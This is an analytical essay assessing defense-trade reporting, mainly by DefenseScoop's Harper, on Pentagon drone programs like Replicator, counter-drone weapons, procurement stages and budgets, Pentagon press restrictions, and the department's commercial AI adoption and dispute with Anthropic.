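Allen gave better evidence that the drones were useful. He described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over. Replicator supplied the brigade with Switchblades and two types of surveillance drone, and the commander found in exercises that they were among his most lethal systems. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought land forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

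### What the secrecy hides

Hicks set a public target, but the department kept the number of systems delivered secret. It confirmed a few products, including the Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600, and reported the first deliveries in May 2024. Outsiders cannot tell how many systems of each type arrived by the deadline or how many military units can use them in combat.

Hicks and Sherman argue that releasing details would have helped China steal designs or prepare defenses. That is a good reason to hide where particular drones are and how they communicate, but a weaker one for withholding a rough total after the deadline, since the department had already announced its goal publicly. Some members of Congress also had trouble getting information, according to the Congressional Research Service, although Hicks and Sherman describe dozens of briefings for lawmakers and their staff.

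The secrecy limited Harper too. His stories are reliable on when Hicks made a choice and what she would not discuss. DefenseScoop also reported on the secrecy itself. In May 2024, Vincent wrote about the department's plans for new classification rules for Replicator and described the initiative as "unapologetically tight-lipped".

### Too few people to test AI

Harper's 2022 story *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* quoted Jon Elliott, the chief of testing at the then-new CDAO. Elliott admitted that the department had always been short of testing experts and said that people who also understood AI were very hard to find. The department could teach AI specialists how the military tests equipment, or teach its existing testers how neural networks make decisions.

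Elliott gave the example of driving a truck 5,000 miles around a track, which is a reasonable test of whether its parts wear out. But an autonomous vehicle could complete the same distance and then fail the first time it encounters something that was not on the track.

Later evidence mostly supports Elliott. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills, so it could not forecast how many people it would need (reported by Defense One, 2023). In August 2024, the Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, was still recommending that the department ensure it had a trained testing workforce.

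The Pentagon has since published more guidance for testers, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers the particular difficulties of testing AI. It has also defined the job of "AI Test & Evaluation Specialist", with duties such as measuring the risks of AI systems. Neither document shows that the department has hired enough people to do the work.

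Elliott's remark alone would be weak evidence that testing needs more staff, because an official in charge of testing has an obvious reason to say so. GAO's finding makes the remark more credible, though GAO examined the whole AI workforce, not just testers.

### Drones over American bases

In February 2025, Harper reported that the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, said the military had detected hundreds of drone incursions at US installations. Hicks and Sherman cite the story in their history to show why the Pentagon needed better defenses against small drones.

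The department had already started to respond in September 2024, when Austin made counter-drone defense the subject of Replicator's second round, Replicator 2. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved its resources to a new task force in August 2025. The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's order.

The commander's statement shows that the military considered the drone incursions serious enough to count and discuss publicly. But the number of detections depends partly on how hard people look for drones, and it doesn't show who flew them or how many were there to spy rather than by accident.

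### Access to the Pentagon

In September 2025, the Pentagon told journalists to agree to new rules or lose their building passes. The first version required journalists to get official approval before releasing even unclassified information. After widespread objections, the department changed the rules and threatened instead to revoke the passes of reporters who "solicited" information from its staff, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Most Pentagon correspondents refused to sign and gave up their passes that October.

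DefenseScoop's response is not publicly documented. Defense One's *Defense Trade Press Statement on Media Restrictions at the Pentagon* (2025), a joint protest by defense publications, argued that access to unclassified areas benefited the public, industry and the department. Only two of the Pentagon Press Association's 110 members, a One America News Network correspondent and a freelancer from India, accepted the rules. Any DefenseScoop reporters who belonged to the association must therefore have refused.

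The New York Times sued in December. In March 2026, a federal judge ruled parts of the policy unconstitutional, and the Pentagon responded by requiring escorts for all journalists in the building. The judge blocked the escort rule too, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pete Hegseth restricts journalists' access inside Pentagon* recounts. In July, an appeals court voted 2–1 to let the rule stand while the case continued, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026).

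Losing a pass probably has a limited effect on reporting like Harper's. LaPlante, Hicks, Gallagher and Elliott all made their remarks at conferences or press events, and a reporter can still phone a spokesperson. The loss matters more afterward, when a reporter wants to ask someone else in the building whether the official's claim is true.

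## Stories based on budgets, contracts and purchasing notices: drones and commercial AI

The Pentagon may announce a new drone several times before any unit receives it. Officials ask companies what they sell, invite offers, request money from Congress, sign contracts and pay for deliveries, and a reporter can write a story at each step. The headlines can look similar, although the early steps don't commit the government to anything.

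| Stage | What a story can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Officials see a need and want to know what companies offer | That they will buy anything |
| Solicitation | Officials have set requirements and invited offers | That any offer will meet them |
| Budget request | What the administration wants to spend | That Congress will agree |
| Appropriation | Congress has provided the money | That the department will spend it on time |
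| Contract ceiling | The most the government can order | How much it will order |
| Money spent | The government has paid a company | That the product works |
| System fielded | Troops have the system | That it works in combat, or that they have enough |

In *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Family of Systems Indefinite Delivery-Indefinite Quantity*, a request for information, the Navy's shipbuilding command (NAVSEA) warned companies that it was not promising a contract or making any other commitment. Contract ceilings are easier to misread because they come with large numbers. In 2020 NAVSEA chose 40 vendors to support its uncrewed vessels, with a ceiling of $982.1 million for all orders, according to its *US Navy Selects Vendors for USV Family of Systems Contracts* (2020). The Navy could have ordered far less than that, or given most of the work to a few of the vendors.

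### Counter-drone weapons for South Korea

In *7th Air Force seeks new counter-drone capabilities for point defense modernization*, Harper (2026) reported on a request for information for "Project Iron Sentry", an effort to protect American forces in South Korea from drones. The Air Force wanted existing, "combat-proven" systems from companies eligible for a Pentagon fund that speeds up purchases and might pay for them.

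Harper's first sentence accurately describes the notice as market research. The story also gives reasons to take the need seriously. North Korea had reportedly begun practicing attacks that combine drones with missiles, and the Air Force's chief of staff had just announced a new weapon system and a new career field for defending bases. A week later, Harper reported in *American Army forces in South Korea adapting to new drone threats* that Lt. Gen. Joe Hilbert had told reporters the 8th Army was changing its tactics in response to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Neither story shows that the Air Force will buy anything.

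The Pentagon's own writers have been less careful. In a July 2025 memo on "drone dominance", Hegseth told the military to treat small drones more like ammunition than like aircraft, and that December the department asked industry about making some 300,000 cheap ones. The headline of Lopez (2025), *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, reads like an order, but according to the article's first sentence, the department only wanted to find out whether companies were willing and able to make them.

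### The Navy's sea drone marketplace

The Navy was further along with medium-sized sea drones. *Navy prepares to add new sea drones and vendors to online marketplace* (Harper, 2026) covered a solicitation for "Phase II" vessels on September 24. Each vessel had to operate without a crew for at least 10 days in the open ocean, carry at least two 20-foot shipping containers weighing 24,000 kilograms each, and be no longer than 90 meters. Companies also needed to have a vessel ready to demonstrate when they applied.

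The Navy would list approved vessels on a website where military organizations could order them. A listing makes a vessel easier to buy but doesn't guarantee orders. Harper's story quotes the requirements in detail but doesn't give the number of Phase II vessels the Navy expected to buy.

Five days later, the Navy announced that it was buying 30 medium sea drones, 10 each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic Technologies. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) reported an average price of $40 million per vessel, which puts the order at about $1.2 billion. The order came from an earlier competition, not the solicitation Harper described. The Navy had picked seven companies for that competition's sea trials and offered $15 million to each one that succeeded.

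DefenseScoop (2026) had covered the original marketplace plan in March. In July, two companies sued the Navy, alleging that it had unfairly excluded them from the program, according to *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy* (Ceder, 2026). The Navy expects the first of the 30 vessels by the end of September 2027, so the fleet had received none of them when these stories were published.

### Kits to make drones autonomous

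Harper's September 2023 DefenseScoop article *Pentagon soliciting industry for adapter and software to convert remotely piloted drones* describes a DARPA solicitation for kits that would let ordinary remotely piloted drones keep working when an enemy jams the operator's signal. An adapter would detect the type of drone it is attached to, and software would then fly the mission through the adapter. In one planned test, a jammed drone would have to continue a reconnaissance flight along a preset route. In another, it would have to navigate to a spot the operator had picked on a video feed.

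The headline refers to converting drones "into autonomous systems", but the tests Harper listed involve flying, mapping and observing. A drone that passed them would not be an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, because it would not select and attack targets.

Companies had to explain how they would install the technology on up to 10,000 drones a month. DARPA offered at most $25 million over 18 months, which works out to $2,500 per drone for a single month of installations at that rate. The money was evidently meant for developing the kit, and the monthly figure for testing whether a design could suit mass production.

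The solicitation led to contracts. DARPA (2024) announced that the program had gone from concept to contract in 70 business days. Aviation Week's *DARPA Selects Five Companies For Drone Autonomy Program* reported that Anduril and RTX would develop the adapter and that the five companies would hold a first demonstration in March. Neither source shows that any unit later received the kits. DARPA mostly develops technology and leaves large purchases to the military services, so even if the kit worked, one of the services would still have to buy it.

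### The Epirus microwave weapon

Harper's *Army awards $66M contract to Epirus for microwave weapon* (DefenseScoop, January 2023) reported that the Army would pay $66.1 million for prototypes of Leonidas, a weapon that disables drones by damaging their electronics. The story concerns a signed contract, which is stronger evidence than a solicitation.

Epirus announced the award itself, and most of the story's performance claims come from the company's press release and data sheet. Harper attributed them properly, including the claim that Leonidas had outperformed six other systems at government tests. Harper also quoted one person with no product to sell, Michael DiGennaro, who led a test team in the Pentagon's counter-drone office. DiGennaro said Leonidas had defeated targets at about the range of weapons already in the field and might become "a little bit more effective". His assessment,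 the most useful quotation in the story, is far more modest than the press release.

The Army didn't immediately answer Breaking Defense's questions about the contract, so the publication turned to the Army's budget documents. These documents described a weapon for defending fixed or nearly fixed sites against swarms of small drones, typically under 55 pounds. Harper's story doesn't mention this narrower purpose, but it does report, citing Epirus, that the system could be towed or mounted on vehicles.

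Epirus had delivered the first prototype to the Army by November 2023, according to Judson (2023) in *Army gets first high-power microwave prototype to counter drone swarms*. Microwave Journal dates the delivery of four systems to May 2024. In July 2025 the Army ordered two second-generation systems for about $43.6 million. They are expected to have more than double the range of the earlier version, according to ASDNews' *Epirus Receives $43.5M Contract from US Army for IFPC-HPM Generation II Systems* (2025), which fits DiGennaro's lukewarm remark about that version.

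The first contract works out to about $16.5 million for each of four weapons, and the second to about $21.8 million for each of two. These are not unit prices, because the first contract also covered support, and the second also covered tests, equipment and spare parts.

The Army's second order suggests that it found the prototypes promising, but two more systems are still a trial. In 2023, Epirus hoped Leonidas would become a "program of record", a regular program with its own place in the budget. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons* that AeroVironment won a $464.8 million Army deal for lasers in September 2026, which the company called the first US production contract for directed-energy weapons. If AeroVironment is right, Leonidas still had no US production contract more than three and a half years after Harper's story.

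Seck (2026) reports in *Marine Corps to get 'production-ready' microwave drone swarm killer* that the Marine Corps also signed an $11 million contract for a vehicle-mounted version of Leonidas. In October 2026 the Pentagon chose Leonidas as one of four weapons for a one-year pilot at American bases. Scanlon (2026) notes in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* that the department did not disclose how many it would use, where it would put them or what the pilot would cost.

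The pilot may help settle whether such weapons save money because they cost less to operate than missiles, a claim Harper's 2023 story repeated without much scrutiny. Army Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, who leads the task force running the pilot, is skeptical of comparisons based only on the cost per shot. An expensive weapon with a low cost per shot saves money only if it fires often enough to offset its purchase price.

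### The $15 million drone wingman

Harper's *Navy aiming for $15M price tag for CCA drones* (DefenseScoop, April 2024) takes its price from a conference, where Rear Adm. Stephen Tedford said the Navy wanted to pay about $15 million for each collaborative combat aircraft (CCA).

Tedford wanted an aircraft that would fly for about 200 hours and perhaps make only 10 launches and landings on a carrier. On its last flight, the Navy would either crash it into an enemy or shoot it down as a practice target. The Navy would buy perhaps 60 at a time instead of 500, and would improve each batch. Tedford also wanted to eliminate the cost of long-term maintenance, which can account for about 70% of what a major weapon costs over its lifetime.

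At $15 million for 200 hours, the airframe alone would cost $75,000 per flight hour. This would be a poor deal for routine patrols but could make sense for a weapon, which is how Tedford wanted people to think of the aircraft.

Harper was suitably cautious in writing that the Navy was "hoping" to pay this price. Trimble added in *U.S. Navy Sets $15 Million Unit Cost Target For Carrier-Based CCAs* that the target was roughly half the Air Force's and that the Navy had so far only studied possible sensors and weapons.

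By October 2025 the Navy was paying for conceptual designs. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Selected To Support U.S. Navy CCA Design Effort* (2025) mentions a strategy of "smaller, frequent purchases", so that part of Tedford's plan had survived. However, Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Issues Five Contracts for Carrier-Based Collaborative Combat Drones* reported that it was unclear whether the Navy still favored a cheap, short-lived aircraft. That December, the Navy tested cooperation between crewed and uncrewed aircraft using target drones as stand-ins, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026). The program was still at the design stage, so there was no finished aircraft to compare with the $15 million price.

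The Air Force, which was building prototypes, said it was beating its cost goal but would not give a figure. In March 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They're Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones* estimated that the goal could be $34 million or lower.

### The $54 billion request

The largest number in this field is the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request of $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which had taken over Replicator's work, up from $225 million the year before. The figures appear in *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The piece misstates Replicator's goal as hundreds of thousands of attack drones by 2028, so its other details deserve some caution.

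The request would have increased the group's budget more than 240-fold, but it relied on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending by simple majority outside the annual budget. In June, senators on the Appropriations Committee doubted that Congress would pass another reconciliation bill for defense (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*).

That month the House Armed Services Committee approved its annual defense policy bill (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). Such bills authorize programs, but appropriations fund them. By August, three of the four main committees had marked up the Pentagon's plans (McDougall, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, 2026).

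The Senate Appropriations Committee produced its version in November. It moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money into the regular budget, according to its *Defense, 2027*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee recommended about $92 billion more than the administration's regular request, for areas including drones and counter-drone technology. It argued that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not bring progress in any of these areas. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the committee made a similar complaint about Golden Dome, the president's missile defense project, while cutting a $17 billion request for it.

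The committee probably did not move all of DAWG's money into the regular budget. Its summary lists $47.2 billion for additional munitions and $9.4 billion for Golden Dome. If both come out of the $92 billion, about $35 billion remains for everything else, including ships, aircraft and drones. That is a rough upper limit on DAWG's share, which could be much smaller.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was also still a committee draft, not law, on November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year it was supposed to fund. The $54.6 billion is therefore what the administration wanted to spend on autonomy, not what the Pentagon has.

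### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone efforts under a four-star officer and handle both the buying and the use of drones. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the department needed legislation and was aiming for October 1, 2027. The headline's "creates" was premature, but the story makes the remaining steps clear.

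Vincent then obtained an internal memo from November 30 with nearer deadlines. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send the president a nominee for commander by January 7. According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if Congress did not pass legislation. That might start some of the work, but Vincent noted that a new unified combatant command must be authorized by law.

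### Commercial AI

The Pentagon buys commercial AI in similar stages. From August 2023 to December 2024, Task Force Lima, a group in the CDAO, studied possible uses of generative AI, which produces text, code and other material on request. The Army's Project Linchpin worked on a common system for developing and testing AI models. In 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the total cost could be far below the $800 million maximum.

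Harper's archive at DefenseScoop includes a 2024 story on contracts for Anduril and Palantir to integrate software for the Army's robotic combat vehicles. Vincent wrote the site's main stories on the Pentagon's later adoption of chatbots. In December 2025 the department announced GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than 3 million troops, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first chatbot on it. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026. All three were cleared for sensitive but unclassified information.

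People who have these tools don't necessarily get much out of them. One official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI before bringing it to the official's office. Another said they could do in 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The second official blamed the platform's restrictions, such as its lack of access to email, so the comparison is not a fair test of the models.

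### The Anthropic dispute

Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon also planned to add it to GenAI.mil. In early 2026 the department demanded that vendors allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that attack without human intervention. Negotiations failed, and in February Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label, usually applied to foreign adversaries, effectively bars defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

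The Pentagon argues that only the law should limit how the military uses its software. Its concern is understandable, because commanders would not want a company's terms of service to constrain them during an operation. Anthropic argues that some lawful uses are still too dangerous to support. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so the two sides' disagreement over these weapons is about a use that could actually happen.

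Whether the Pentagon should accept such limits is a separate question from whether it may punish a company for insisting on them. The Pentagon could have bought from another company. Anthropic sued over the designation, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled the government's actions "illegal and baseless". In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case.

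The department had meanwhile been replacing Claude. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the transition was complete, including all the work on the Maven Smart System. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. That is a good argument for having several suppliers, but it doesn't justify excluding one. Michael also claimed that Maven users preferred ChatGPT to Claude, but his department was in court against Anthropic, and the story quotes no Maven users.

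Seventeen former officials, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, urged the full appeals court on October 20 to rehear the case. They argued that the security rationale was a pretext, since the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before preparing a formal justification. They also warned that the ruling would apply nationwide, because Congress gave that court exclusive jurisdiction over these designations. Vincent (2026) reported this the next day in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, when the ruling for the Pentagon still stood. Madison Alder of FedScoop contributed to that story, and Harper's byline is on none of the three.
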